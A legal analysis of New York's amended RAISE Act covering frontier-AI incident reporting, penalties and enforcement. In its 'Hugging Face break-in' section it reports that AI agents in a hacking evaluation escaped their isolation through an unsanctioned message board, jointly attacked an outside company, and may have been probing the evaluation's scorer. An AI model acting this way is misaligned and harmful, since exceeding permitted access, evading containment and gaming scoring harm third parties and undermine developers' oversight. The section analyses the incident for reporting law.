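California gives developers fifteen days from discovering an incident. If Larkmoor discovered the incident when its panel decided on Wednesday, its California report would be due on a Thursday, two weeks after its New York report. The New York office will often receive a hurried first account from developers who are still working out what happened. California's officials can expect a more reliable account, but it may arrive too late for them to help contain the incident. New York's deadline suits a law about fast-moving dangers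 better, provided the office is reasonably patient with early mistakes.

### From the Attorney General to the office

The signed bill required a large developer to report each safety incident to both the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Counsel Stack's *§ 1421. Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* preserves the text of that provision. The amended Act has the same 72-hour deadline, with nearly the same two starting points, but the report goes only to the office in DFS.

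There is a reasonable case for the change. DFS has a secure portal and long practice in handling confidential reports. A company may also write more candidly to an office that administers the law than to the prosecutor who can sue it for millions of dollars, although the office can pass any report to the Attorney General and must consider doing so, which weakens this argument.

The homeland security division lost more, because it is no longer guaranteed a copy of incident reports and the Act does not require the office to consider sending one. The division could still receive a 24-hour disclosure as the appropriate authority, and the office can forward reports to it at its discretion. A standing arrangement to forward any report that suggests a continuing danger would restore most of what the division lost without new legislation.

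The office may also share reports with "other governmental entities", which the Act does not limit to New York. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing financial-regulatory platform as a secure channel between states. This would use DFS's position as a financial regulator and help states that have no reporting law. The main risk is to confidentiality, because New York can exempt the reports it sends from its own records law but not from the receiving state's.

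### Summaries of risk from internal use

The public does not see a model that a company uses only in-house, for example to write software or conduct research. Such a model might be more capable than anything on sale and might have access to the company's own systems. Large frontier developers must therefore send the office a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months. Smaller frontier developers are exempt, although their models could pose the same danger.

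The developer keeps its assessment of catastrophic risks and files a summary that covers only internal use. The Act does not set the summary's length or contents. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* makes the duty sound stronger than it is by describing these filings as "quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks".

Read literally, the duty to summarise "any" assessment requires no filing from a developer that has made none in the last three months. A large developer cannot avoid assessments indefinitely, since it must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages risk from internal use. But the developer decides how often the framework requires an assessment. The office could reasonably ask for a short notice when no assessment took place, so that it can tell whether a developer had nothing to report or missed a filing.

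Under DFS's thirty-day guidance, the summary for the first quarter of 2027 is due by 30 April, and the next three are due by 30 July, 30 October and 30 January 2028. Developers probably do not owe a summary in January 2027 for the last quarter of 2026, because the Act was not yet in force, but the National Law Review advises them to confirm the reporting period with the office.

A developer can request another reasonable schedule in writing, but the three-month rule applies unless the office agrees. Larkmoor might ask to file every four months to match its internal reviews, or after each major training run. California's SB 53 gives developers more freedom, letting them set another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing. Requiring agreement, as New York does, is an improvement because a company whose models are changing quickly should not be able to put itself on an annual schedule.

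A developer can send the same internal-use summary to New York and California if the dates match. Cal OES, California's emergency office, accepts both these summaries and incident reports through its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

New York made a small mistake when it adapted California's text. Section 1422 exempts reports on internal use from the public records law, but it refers to reports "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", and the duty to send them is in section 1422 itself. California puts that duty in its transparency section, so the drafters probably moved it and forgot to update the reference. Someone seeking the reports could argue that the exemption does not cover them. That argument should fail, because it would leave the exemption with almost nothing to cover, and the office must also protect the reports from unauthorised access. The legislature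 should still correct the reference.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI did not have to report this to New York because the Act was not yet in force, but the case is a good test of the Act's definition of a safety incident.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents were taking part in an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unsanctioned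 message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Neither account gives any sign of a death, an injury or damage approaching $1 billion. OpenAI had arguably lost control of the agents, but three of the four kinds of incident require harm, so only the fourth, deception, could apply.

The exception for evaluations would probably not have helped OpenAI, because it covers an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. It is less clear whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Deceiving Hugging Face would not count, since the Act covers only deception of the developer. The agents certainly got around OpenAI's attempt to isolate them, but a model can get past a control without deceiving anyone, for example by using a channel that nobody had closed. Whether they deceived OpenAI would depend on whether they concealed what they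 were doing. METR's view that they mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked does not show whether they did, since they might have wanted to mislead OpenAI about their abilities or simply to get a higher score.

The episode would also have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Act's definition lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one way a catastrophe could occur, and a joint attack by hundreds of agents on a real company is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. OpenAI could reply that a break-in at one company does not show a risk of fifty deaths or $1 billion in damage.

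A cautious developer would have reported the break-in, but the amended Act does not clearly require it. The case for reporting would have been much easier to make under the signed bill, because the agents acted autonomously in ways no user had requested and a control failed badly. The only serious dispute would have been whether the incident increased the risk of critical harm. A reporting law for frontier AI should cover an event like this without an argument over the meaning of deception.

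The Act might not have applied at all if the agents ran on a model that was not available in New York and operated entirely outside the state.

If the Act had applied, the reporting period would have started on 20 July at the latest, because a finding that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible is a reasonable belief. OpenAI's report would then have been due by 23 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but that would have started the period only if OpenAI already knew facts that pointed to its own agents. The period runs from when a developer learns the facts, and section 1422 does not require the developer to search its records for them. A company that monitors its models badly may therefore get more time to report.

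California's law was in force in July and has the same definition, so OpenAI had to consider whether the break-in qualified there. If it did, the report was due on 4 August. Cal OES takes these reports confidentially, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI filed one or how the state would have interpreted the definition.

### Accepting a federal standard

The office may let developers follow a federal incident reporting standard instead of New York's, a power that Davis Polk lists among the office's main tasks. The office must designate the standard by regulation, and the standard must be close to New York's and aimed at catastrophic risk.

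A federal copy of California's fifteen-day rule would almost certainly fail because its deadline is too long. A 96-hour rule that covered near misses more fully would be harder to judge, and the Act leaves that decision to the office. A general cybersecurity rule might have the right deadline but still fail because it was not aimed at catastrophic risk.

Substitution would cover only the 72-hour and 24-hour reporting duties. A large developer would still send its internal risk summaries to New York, and the office would still get copies of the incident reports. New York would lose very little information, and developers would have one fewer set of deadlines to meet. Under federal preemption, by contrast, the office would have no say in whether the replacement was good enough.

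As of early December 2026, there appears to be no federal reporting standard the office could accept. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act or any other comprehensive AI law, and DFS does not seem to have adopted a regulation designating one. Developers should therefore prepare to report directly to the office from 1 January.

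## The Attorney General's lawsuit and its penalties

A large frontier developer that misses a reporting deadline, or breaks certain other rules in the Act, risks a lawsuit from the Attorney General. Section 1427 lets her sue for a civil penalty, a sum of money that a court orders the developer to pay. According to the New York State Senate's text of the section, she may do so when a large frontier developer:

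- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the Act requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement that section 1421 prohibits;
- fails to report an incident as section 1422 requires;
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

Hochul's December 2025 announcement on EIN Presswire mentioned lawsuits only for failing to submit required reporting and for making false statements. The announcement has no legal force, but it left out the most important ground, which is a company's failure to follow its own framework. A company that does this may be doing something dangerous, while the other grounds concern what it publishes or reports.

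### What the Attorney General has to prove

In every case, the Attorney General must show that the defendant was a large frontier developer when it broke the rule. Larkmoor, the invented Boston company, becomes one on 1 January 2028. If its chief executive makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk in December 2027, the statement is unlawful, but section 1427 provides no penalty for it. The same statement in January 2028 could cost Larkmoor $1 million. A company that disputes its status will probably contest its computing total rather than its revenue, which is easier to document.

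None of the four grounds requires proof that anyone suffered harm or that the developer meant to break the law. A misleading statement can be excused if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but there is no similar exception for a missing document, an unreported incident or a failure to follow the framework.

The easiest violation to prove is a failure to publish or submit a required document. Developers must post their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites, where any investigator can check for them, and the office will know whether a large developer has sent its summaries of internal risk.

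A violation is harder to prove when the required document exists but falls short. A framework that omits one of the ten required topics plainly fails to comply. But if it covers the security of model weights in two vague sentences, the Attorney General has to persuade a court that they do not describe the subject "in detail". She cannot win by showing that the security itself is poor. If the developer has redacted the relevant passage, she has to show that the redaction was not necessary for one of the reasons the Act allows.

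It is unclear whether this ground also covers registration. The section refers to documents that a developer must publish or transmit, but the Act says a developer "files" a disclosure statement. A developer could argue that the legislature chose a different word because it had given registration its own daily fine. The Attorney General could reply that filing through an online portal transmits a document. She could add that section 1428, in the New York State Senate's copy of the amendment, makes the office's fine "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the Act.

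In a lawsuit over a misleading statement, the Attorney General must prove that the developer made the statement, that it was materially false or misleading, and that it concerned catastrophic risk or the developer's compliance with its framework. She does not have to show that anyone believed it. The Act does not specify which side must prove whether the statement was honest and reasonable. It would make sense to put that burden on the developer, which has the drafts, emails and test results behind the statement.

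An unreported incident is likely to be the hardest case. The Attorney General has to prove that a critical safety incident happened, that the developer had determined this or knew enough to reasonably believe it, and that 72 hours then passed without a report. Because the duty is to report actual incidents, a developer that suspected one and did not report it has not broken the rule if none happened. For an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, she would have to win difficult technical arguments about deception and catastrophic risk, and the developer would have most of the evidence.

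The penalties in section 1427 should also apply when a developer fails to tell an appropriate authority about an imminently dangerous incident within 24 hours. Section 1422 requires the developer to "disclose" such an incident, but section 1427 penalises a failure to "report" one. A developer that told the office on time but never warned the police could therefore argue that it had made the only report the Act requires. That reading would leave the most urgent duty in the Act without a penalty. Section 1427 also covers failing to report an incident "as required by" section 1422, and telling the police about an incident is reporting it in any ordinary sense.

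To show that a developer broke its own framework, the Attorney General has to identify a commitment and prove that the developer did not keep it. Suppose Larkmoor's framework promises outside evaluators four weeks with each new model, and Larkmoor gives them ten days. She could prove the violation with little more than the dates. If the framework had promised only "appropriate" access, she would have to persuade a court that ten days was inappropriate. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to remove numbers and dates from the framework. The main rule against this is the requirement to describe practices in detail.

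The Attorney General must also establish which version of the framework applied. A developer has thirty days to publish a material change, so Larkmoor could claim that it had already cut the four weeks to ten days internally and was about to publish the change. She could answer that a developer must follow the framework on its website until it posts a new one. The Act does not settle this, and she would want to see dated internal records before accepting Larkmoor's claim.

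### The maximum penalties

The amended Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. AGORA's unofficial copy of the signed bill, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), has maximums of $10 million and $30 million. California's maximum does not rise for repeat violations. Public.Law's copy of SB 53's penalty section, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, lists the same four grounds as New York and sets a penalty that "does not exceed one million dollars ($1,000,000) per violation".

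The table shows the most a court could award if the state proved several violations and each one after the first counted as a subsequent violation.

| Proven violations | Signed bill | SB 53 | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Three | $70 million | $3 million | $7 million |
| Ten | $280 million | $10 million | $28 million |

For three violations, the signed bill allowed penalties of up to $70 million ($10 million for the first and $30 million for each of the others). The amended Act allows up to $7 million ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others). New York's maximum is now a tenth of the signed bill's for any number of violations, and it approaches three times California's as violations accumulate. A company whose conduct broke both states' laws could owe penalties in each, so three violations could cost it up to $7 million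 in New York and $3 million in California.

The signed bill's penalties also covered more conduct. They applied to any breach of its section 1421, which contained nearly all of a developer's duties, including the ban on dangerous deployments. A court could have imposed $10 million for a single dangerous release, even if the company's own protocol allowed it.

California made the same cut to SB 53's maximum penalty before New York copied the bill. Amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

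Readers who look up New York's penalties may still find the old figures. Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026) reproduces the signed bill's violations section, with maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million. The amended Act uses § 1422 for incident reporting.

For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue and a $3 million penalty is 0.6%.

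The penalties quickly become smaller relative to revenue as companies grow. Ostrane, the largest of the hypothetical companies used to illustrate the cost assessment, has annual revenue of $31 billion, so it takes in $3 million in about fifty minutes. To reach 1% of Ostrane's annual revenue, the Attorney General would have to prove 104 violations and win the maximum penalty for each, compared with 11 under the signed bill.

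### What counts as one violation

The Act does not define a violation, although the size of the penalty depends on how many there are. Suppose Larkmoor goes ninety days without publishing a framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million if this is one violation, but $268 million, or more than 40% of Larkmoor's annual revenue, if each day is a separate violation.

Counting one violation, rather than one for each day, is much the better reading. Legislatures normally write it into the law when they want to count by the day, and section 1427 has no such wording. The office's fine for failing to register, by contrast, is charged by the day. Nelson Mullins' *New York laws raise the bar in addressing AI safety* describes a New York law on AI companions (chatbots that simulate a relationship with the user) that allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section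 22757.4* shows that a California AI law treats each day as "a discrete violation".

The wording of the grounds also suggests how to count some violations. The section penalises failure to publish "a compliant document", so a framework that omits three topics is probably one violation. It refers to "a statement" and "an incident", so two misleading blog posts are probably two violations. It is less clear how many violations a company commits by repeating the same false sentence in twenty interviews.

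Breaches of a framework are the hardest violations to count. If Larkmoor breaks five separate commitments in its framework when releasing one model, that could count as one violation or five. The maximum penalty is $1 million for one violation and $13 million for five.

A single lapse could also fall under several grounds. If Larkmoor skips a test that its framework requires, doesn't disclose this in the model's transparency report and announces that it has followed its framework in full, the Attorney General could allege three violations. Larkmoor would argue that she was punishing it three times for one missing test, but she could fairly answer that the public needs protection from the false announcement as well as from the untested model.

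The Act does not explain when a violation is "subsequent" either. The word could cover any violation that comes after another, even if the Attorney General proves both in the same lawsuit, or only a violation that a company commits after a court has found it liable. On the first reading, Larkmoor would owe at most $7 million for three violations. On the second, if this were its first lawsuit, it would owe at most $1 million for each violation, or $3 million in total, the same as in California.

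The $7 million figure seems more likely to be right. The section contrasts "a first violation" with each subsequent one without mentioning an earlier judgment, and a company can have only one first violation in the ordinary sense of the words. There is still a good argument for applying the higher penalty only after a court has ruled on an earlier violation, because higher penalties for repeat offenders are usually meant to punish those who have ignored a warning.

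The court must set the amount according to "the severity of the violation", but the Act lists no factors for judging severity. It could depend on how much danger the violation created, how long it lasted or how deliberate it was. A company's wealth is harder to treat as part of severity. Ostrane could argue that its missing framework is no more severe a violation than Larkmoor's and that its penalty should be no larger, even though the same penalty would hurt Ostrane fifty times less. The Act also sets no minimum, so a court could award a few thousand dollars for a minor omission.

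### The lost power to seek court orders

The signed bill allowed the Attorney General to seek "injunctive or declaratory relief" for the same violations that carried penalties. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and declaratory relief is a formal ruling on what the law requires. The amended section 1427 provides only for monetary penalties.

The difference matters most when a company would rather pay than comply. Under the signed bill, a court could have ordered a developer to publish its safety protocol, and disobeying the order would have been contempt of court. Under the amended Act, a developer could pay a penalty of up to $1 million and still refuse to publish a framework. The Attorney General would then have to sue again and argue that the continued refusal was a subsequent violation.

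Developers and the state may honestly disagree about when a model is "substantially modified" and needs a new transparency report. A declaratory ruling could have settled that without penalising anyone, which would have helped companies too. Section 1427 gives the Attorney General no express way to get a court to settle such a question except by accusing a developer of a violation.

The injunction mattered even more alongside the deployment ban, because together they would have let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a company from running a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. The amended Act has no equivalent. Even if a company releases a model in clear breach of its own framework, section 1427 provides only for a penalty afterwards.

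The omission probably came from California's text, since SB 53's penalty section has no injunction clause. According to Nelson Mullins, New York's AI companion law does let the Attorney General seek an injunction against an operator that has broken the rules or is about to. She therefore has a clearer power to stop a badly designed companion chatbot than to stop a developer from ignoring its plan for preventing a catastrophe.

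Executive Law 63(12), a general New York statute against repeated or persistent illegality in business, may give the Attorney General another route to an injunction. In *Lefkowitz v. E. F. G. Baby Products Co* (Reynolds, 1973), a state appeals court held that 63(12) allows an injunction against repeated violations of another statute, even if that statute doesn't empower the Attorney General to seek one.

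### Limits and defences

Section 1427 does not let private individuals or companies sue over violations of the Act. If Larkmoor fails to report an incident, neither a person injured in the incident nor a competitor that spent money on complying can sue over the missing report. The signed bill had the same rule. California's law has a similar effect because only the state's Attorney General can recover the penalty.

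This limit makes enforcement depend heavily on one official, because nobody else can sue if she lacks the staff or the inclination. It also spares developers from defending themselves against hundreds of private lawsuits over missing items in a document. If they faced that risk, they might publish as little as possible.

The section also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that California's law has no such clause. This argument will seldom decide a case under section 1427, because the Attorney General does not have to prove harm. If thieves steal Larkmoor's weights and use the model to injure someone, the thieves are to blame for the injury, but Larkmoor must still report the incident.

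The argument could still reduce the penalty. A developer might say that its late report was a less severe violation because an outsider caused the damage and an earlier report would not have prevented it. The clause could matter more when victims sue under other laws, since causing harm is central to those cases.

The Act leaves those other laws in place, because section 1424 makes its duties "cumulative" with theirs. A developer cannot defend a negligence claim by arguing that the Act replaced its ordinary duty of care. The injured person could also try to use the developer's published framework as evidence. If Larkmoor's framework said a certain test was necessary before release and Larkmoor skipped it, the company would have trouble arguing to a jury that the test did not matter.

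The Attorney General keeps her other powers. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* lists the SHIELD Act, a New York law on data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that she can enforce through civil suits. States have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, and a few have filed or are considering cases over AI agents that intruded on other organisations' websites. According to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), these cases have generally relied on broad consumer protection laws. If an AI system harms New Yorkers in 2027, the Attorney General may well find such a law more useful than the RAISE Act, which was not designed to compensate anyone.

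### Whether the penalties are too small

Pandectes, a vendor of privacy compliance software, acknowledges that SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty "may seem modest" given the size of frontier AI companies. But it argues that the penalty matters mainly because it turns non-compliance from a reputational risk into a legal one. The same criticism and defence could be made of New York's penalties.

Suppose, for example, that Ostrane's framework requires a six-week safety test, and that skipping it would bring forward a release and earn the company an extra $50 million. Ostrane thinks there is a 50% chance that the Attorney General will find out, sue and win the maximum penalty. The expected penalty for a first violation is $500,000, so a company that thought only about money would skip the test.

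Under the signed bill's maximums, the expected penalty would have been $5 million, or $15 million for a later violation. Ostrane would still have profited, so restoring the old figures would not be enough to deter the largest developers. The maximum would have to rise with revenue, or the Attorney General would need the power to get a court order stopping the release and taking away the $50 million.

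Hochul's main argument for following California was uniformity. Illinois has since passed a similar law, and Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says the three states' laws have created a "de facto national standard" for safety and incident reporting by the most advanced developers.

Uniformity is a good reason for New York to match California's definitions and required documents, but a weak reason to match its penalties. A company that obeys both laws pays no penalties in either state, so a higher maximum in New York would not add to its paperwork. New York did not fully match California's penalties, because it kept a higher maximum for later violations.

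A better argument for lower penalties is that the amended Act mostly punishes failures of disclosure. A $30 million maximum made more sense when it could apply to releasing a dangerous model, and would look excessive for a transparency report that omitted the model's supported languages. But courts already have to consider severity, so a high maximum would not force them to impose a large penalty for a small mistake. The lower maximum mainly limits the penalties they can impose for serious violations.

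The reputational damage from a lawsuit is a more convincing reason to think the Act will have some effect. In a public complaint, the Attorney General would accuse a company of misleading people about catastrophic risk or breaking its own safety promises. The company's customers, investors and staff would notice. The lawsuit could also force the company to hand over internal emails and test results. All this would probably hurt a well-known developer much more than a $1 million penalty.

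Reputation is a weaker deterrent for a company that sells mainly to other businesses and has little public profile. The deterrent also depends on the Attorney General bringing cases. If she settled quietly for small sums, or went years without suing, developers would reasonably conclude that the risk was low. The first few cases will therefore matter more than the statute's maximum penalties.

### The ASSET Unit

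The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which James announced on 17 November, will handle those cases. According to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight*, it will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act from 1 January. Crowell & Moring say the unit is part of the Attorney General's Economic Justice Division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology.

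The unit's responsibilities extend well beyond frontier models. It will enforce the state's other AI laws, develop policy proposals and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the Attorney General's office. Its stated priorities are data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety. None of these is specific to catastrophic risk, although cybersecurity overlaps with it.

Besides the RAISE Act, James cited the companion chatbot law, the SHIELD Act, a law requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers, and the criminal ban on sharing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent in her announcement. The unit will therefore deal with many businesses that have never trained a model. Crowell & Moring warns that companies that only use AI also face legal risk, but that risk comes from these other laws, because Section 1427 applies only to large frontier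 developers.

This breadth could crowd out RAISE Act work. Chatbots that harm children and scams that use cloned voices produce identifiable victims and steady complaints. A vague paragraph in a safety framework can conceal a more serious danger without producing either. James will have to set aside some of the unit's time for violations that nobody has complained about.

The Legal 500 reported on 27 November that James's office was recruiting attorneys for the unit. It also suggested that the unit is the first state enforcement team to focus solely on AI, since other attorneys general have used task forces. Recruiting this late is less of a problem for the unit than for the DFS office, which needs to receive filings from the first day. The Attorney General can sue only over violations from 1 January onwards, and preparing a case would normally take months.

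The unit will have some experience to draw on, because James's office directly supported the drafting of the RAISE Act, according to Mondaq. To prove that a company departed from its framework, the unit will need, besides lawyers, people who can read evaluation records and recognise a test that the company ran badly or cut short. It can hire its own experts or borrow them from other agencies, though a borrowed expert may be less free to spend months on a lawsuit.

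The unit's policy role may prove nearly as useful as its lawsuits. If its first investigations show that developers would rather pay penalties than publish what the law requires, James will have evidence to support asking the legislature to restore the injunction clause.

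## Which authority can act on which failure

The Attorney General can sue only over failures she knows about, but large developers send their confidential filings to the office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), not to her. One subdivision of section 1422 allows the office to share information with her but does not require it to.

### How a referral works

The New York State Senate's text of section 1422(5) lets the office send other government bodies reports of critical safety incidents, including those from the public, and large developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office can weigh the severity of the incident, any continuing danger, legal obligations and the need to coordinate with other agencies. It can also weigh the risk that sharing a report would expose trade secrets or endanger public safety, national security or a developer's cybersecurity.

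The Attorney General is slightly better placed than other agencies, because the office "shall consider" sending her these documents "as appropriate". But the office does not have to send them, and could decide against sending even a report of a fatal loss of control. The Act sets no deadline for the decision, and the office does not have to explain it or tell her that the report exists, which makes the decision hard for her to challenge.

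The attorney general can sue without consulting the office or receiving a referral from it. The New York State Senate's copy of section 1427 lists her four grounds for suing without mentioning the office. A developer could not get the case dismissed on the ground that the office had seen no problem. She can also ask the office for a particular report, but the office can refuse.

Section 1422(5) covers information going from the office to the Attorney General, but not the reverse. If an engineer tells the Attorney General about an unreported incident, no provision requires the Attorney General to tell the office, whose staff may be better able to judge how dangerous the incident is.

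A report that the office forwards stays exempt from New York's public records law, but the exemption does not cover court filings. If the Attorney General quoted an incident report in a complaint, the quotation would become public unless the court sealed it. The office may therefore hesitate to refer a report full of technical detail, even if it describes a clear violation.

DFS and the Attorney General do not appear to have published an agreement on what they will send each other under the RAISE Act, and when, though state agencies that share work often sign one. WRFA's account of Hochul's September announcement says only that the office "may transmit" reports to other authorities. Crowell & Moring's account of James's November announcement does not mention an agreement, though an unpublished one may exist. The two sides are at least cooperating in public, since James spoke about penalties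 at Hochul's event on 21 September, according to Infobae.

### What the Attorney General can learn without the office

The easiest evidence for her to get is what developers publish. Her staff can check that each required document is online, and they can save weekly copies of a framework to see whether the company explained its changes within thirty days. They can also compare a company's public claims with its documents. If a chief executive says outside experts tested a model thoroughly but the transparency report describes only a small role for them, that is a reason to investigate.

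Published documents seldom reveal whether a company does what it promises, so Attorney General James needs information from people inside. On 17 September 2026, she urged workers who knew of "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to report it to the state (Gurrieri, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*, 2026). Her alert sends them to a secure portal where they can stay anonymous, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Mondaq expects the alert to draw in former employees and contractors as well as current staff, and advises companies to check that their internal channels for safety concerns work.

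The alert came more than three months before the Act takes effect, so a tip about something a company did in 2026 cannot support a penalty under section 1427. It could still support a case under another law, or help her staff decide which companies to watch in January.

In the alert, the Attorney General also invites reports of conduct that she can't punish under the Act. Suppose an engineer reports that their company is about to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Without the signed bill's deployment ban, the Attorney General would have no claim under the Act unless the company had failed to follow its framework or misled the public.

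Workers also have to feel safe enough to use the portal. The first draft of the RAISE Act would have protected them with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee for each act of retaliation, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The amended Act has no such protection, so workers must rely on general employment law.

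The most relevant law, section 740 of New York's Labor Law, protects an employee who reports conduct that the employee reasonably believes is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", as Fisher Phillips' *New York Employers Must Prepare for Strengthened Whistleblower Protections* explains. The protection applies even if the employee turns out to be wrong. It will become more useful in January, when the RAISE Act starts requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks. An employee who reports that the company skipped a promised test will then be reporting a violation of the law, not just of company policy. Section 740 is less certain to help an engineer in San Francisco, who would probably have to rely on California's protections.

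In *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier argues that attorneys general know too little about how people use AI and that a dedicated complaints service would help them find bad products early. He concedes that the people who complain may not be typical of the public. His proposal suits faulty chatbots and scams but would do much less for the RAISE Act, because he assumes that consumers always see AI failures first. When a company uses a model only in-house, its own staff see the problem first and consumers may never see it.

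The Attorney General can also subpoena documents under Executive Law 63(12), the same law that lets her seek injunctions. In June 2026, a group of states subpoenaed OpenAI for internal documents on user data, the safety of minors and advertising. New York was among them, according to two anonymous sources in The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI*. None of those subjects is catastrophic risk, but the investigation shows that state attorneys general can demand internal documents from a large AI company without help from a specialist regulator.

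The office receives confidential information every three months, but the Act gives it no express power to demand more. The Attorney General has strong powers to demand information but may not know what to ask for.

### What reaches only the office

Some information regularly reaches the state only through the office. Developers send incident reports to the office alone, and the public's submissions through the office's form also go there, not to the Attorney General. The signed bill would have sent incident reports directly to her. The first draft went further and, according to Whistleblower Network News, required developers to report their yearly computing costs to her along with an audit report.

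The quarterly summaries of internal risk are the most valuable documents that the attorney general will not automatically see. Narayan points out that most of the agents in July's attack on Hugging Face were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. A summary covering such a model might be the state's only warning, and it would go to DFS.

The office will also be the first to know when a developer fails to submit a document. Section 1422(5) tells the office to consider sending the Attorney General "such reports or summaries" but, read literally, does not require it to consider telling her that a summary is missing. The office can still tell her, because the confidentiality rules protect what developers submit, not the fact that they submitted nothing. Sensible officials would do so, but the legislature should have required it.

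### Failures and authorities

The table covers failures by large frontier developers. "Suit" means a civil action for penalties under section 1427.

| Failure | What the office can do | What the Attorney General can do | Who is likely to know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registration | Fine of $1,000 a day, after a hearing | Probably a suit, but the wording is disputed | The office |
| Unpaid cost assessment | Levy the amount owed, after a hearing | No suit | DFS |
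| No framework | No penalty | Suit | Anyone who checks the website |
| Framework ignored | No penalty | Suit | The company's staff |
| Misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework | No penalty | Suit | The company's staff |
| Late incident report | No penalty | Suit | The company's staff |
| No 24-hour disclosure of an imminent danger | No penalty | Probably a suit | The company's staff |
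| Missing quarterly summary | No penalty | Suit | The office |
| Breach of an office rule | No penalty for the breach itself | Suit if the rule requires a document | Depends on the rule |

The office can penalise only two of the nine failures, both administrative. The Attorney General handles all the safety-related failures but is seldom the first to learn of them.

A company's staff are the first to know about four of the failures, and in many cases a tip will be the only way for either authority to find out. The September alert is therefore important to enforcement even though it is outside the Act.

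### Where the powers overlap

A large developer that does not register can face the daily fine. Whether it can also be sued depends on whether a disclosure statement that developers "file" counts as a document they "transmit".

The rest of the Act does not sharply distinguish filing from transmitting. Section 1422 refers to a developer "filing" an incident report, which the developer plainly also transmits. Section 1428, in the New York State Senate's copy, also preserves "any other penalty or liability", but a developer could answer that this means only penalties for separate failures, such as having no framework. The developer could add that New York took the wording of section 1427 from California, which has no registration system, so whoever first wrote it cannot have had registration in mind.

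The Attorney General's argument is somewhat stronger, because the legislature enacted both sections together. If she is right, a company that stayed unregistered for a year could owe $365,000 in fines and up to $1 million more in court. The total would be nearly four times the fine alone, though still small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

The order of the two cases could matter more than the amounts, because New York courts sometimes treat a question that an agency decided after a proper hearing as settled in a later lawsuit. Suppose Larkmoor, the invented Boston company, denies being a large frontier developer, and the office decides after a hearing that it is one and fines it $60,000. The Attorney General might then rely on that finding in a much larger case over Larkmoor's missing framework. Larkmoor might therefore spend far more than $60,000 fighting the fine.

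The two bodies' roles also overlap on regulations. The Attorney General normally represents state agencies in court, so her lawyers would probably defend the office's regulations if a developer challenged them. Those lawyers would want some say in how the office drafts them.

### Failures that carry no penalty

The largest gap is in enforcement against smaller frontier developers, which have duties under section 1422 and the New York State Senate's text of section 1421 but face no penalty for breaking them. A start-up with $90 million in revenue could hide a fatal loss of control without facing a penalty under the Act.

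The Act preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026), so the Attorney General might be able to act against such a company under other laws, two of which look useful.

The FAIR Business Practices Act extended New York's consumer protection law from deceptive conduct to unfair and abusive conduct. Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) explains that only the Attorney General can sue over the new categories. State courts had limited her to conduct aimed at consumers or affecting the public at large. The Act removed that limit, so she can now protect businesses and non-profit organisations too. This helps because a small AI developer may sell mainly to other companies. If a developer told those customers that its model could not assist with biological weapons, knowing that it could, she would have a good case. A failure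 to report an incident to the state fits the law less well, because missing a filing is not in itself unfair to any customer.

Executive Law 63(12) fits that failure better. It covers repeated or persistent illegality, so the Attorney General could ask a court to order a developer to file reports it kept refusing to file. The developer would object that the legislature had deliberately spared smaller companies. She would answer that the legislature exempted them from the penalties but not the duties, and that the order would only make the company do what the Act already requires. That answer is convincing for an injunction but much less so if she also asked for money. A single missed report might not count as persistent.

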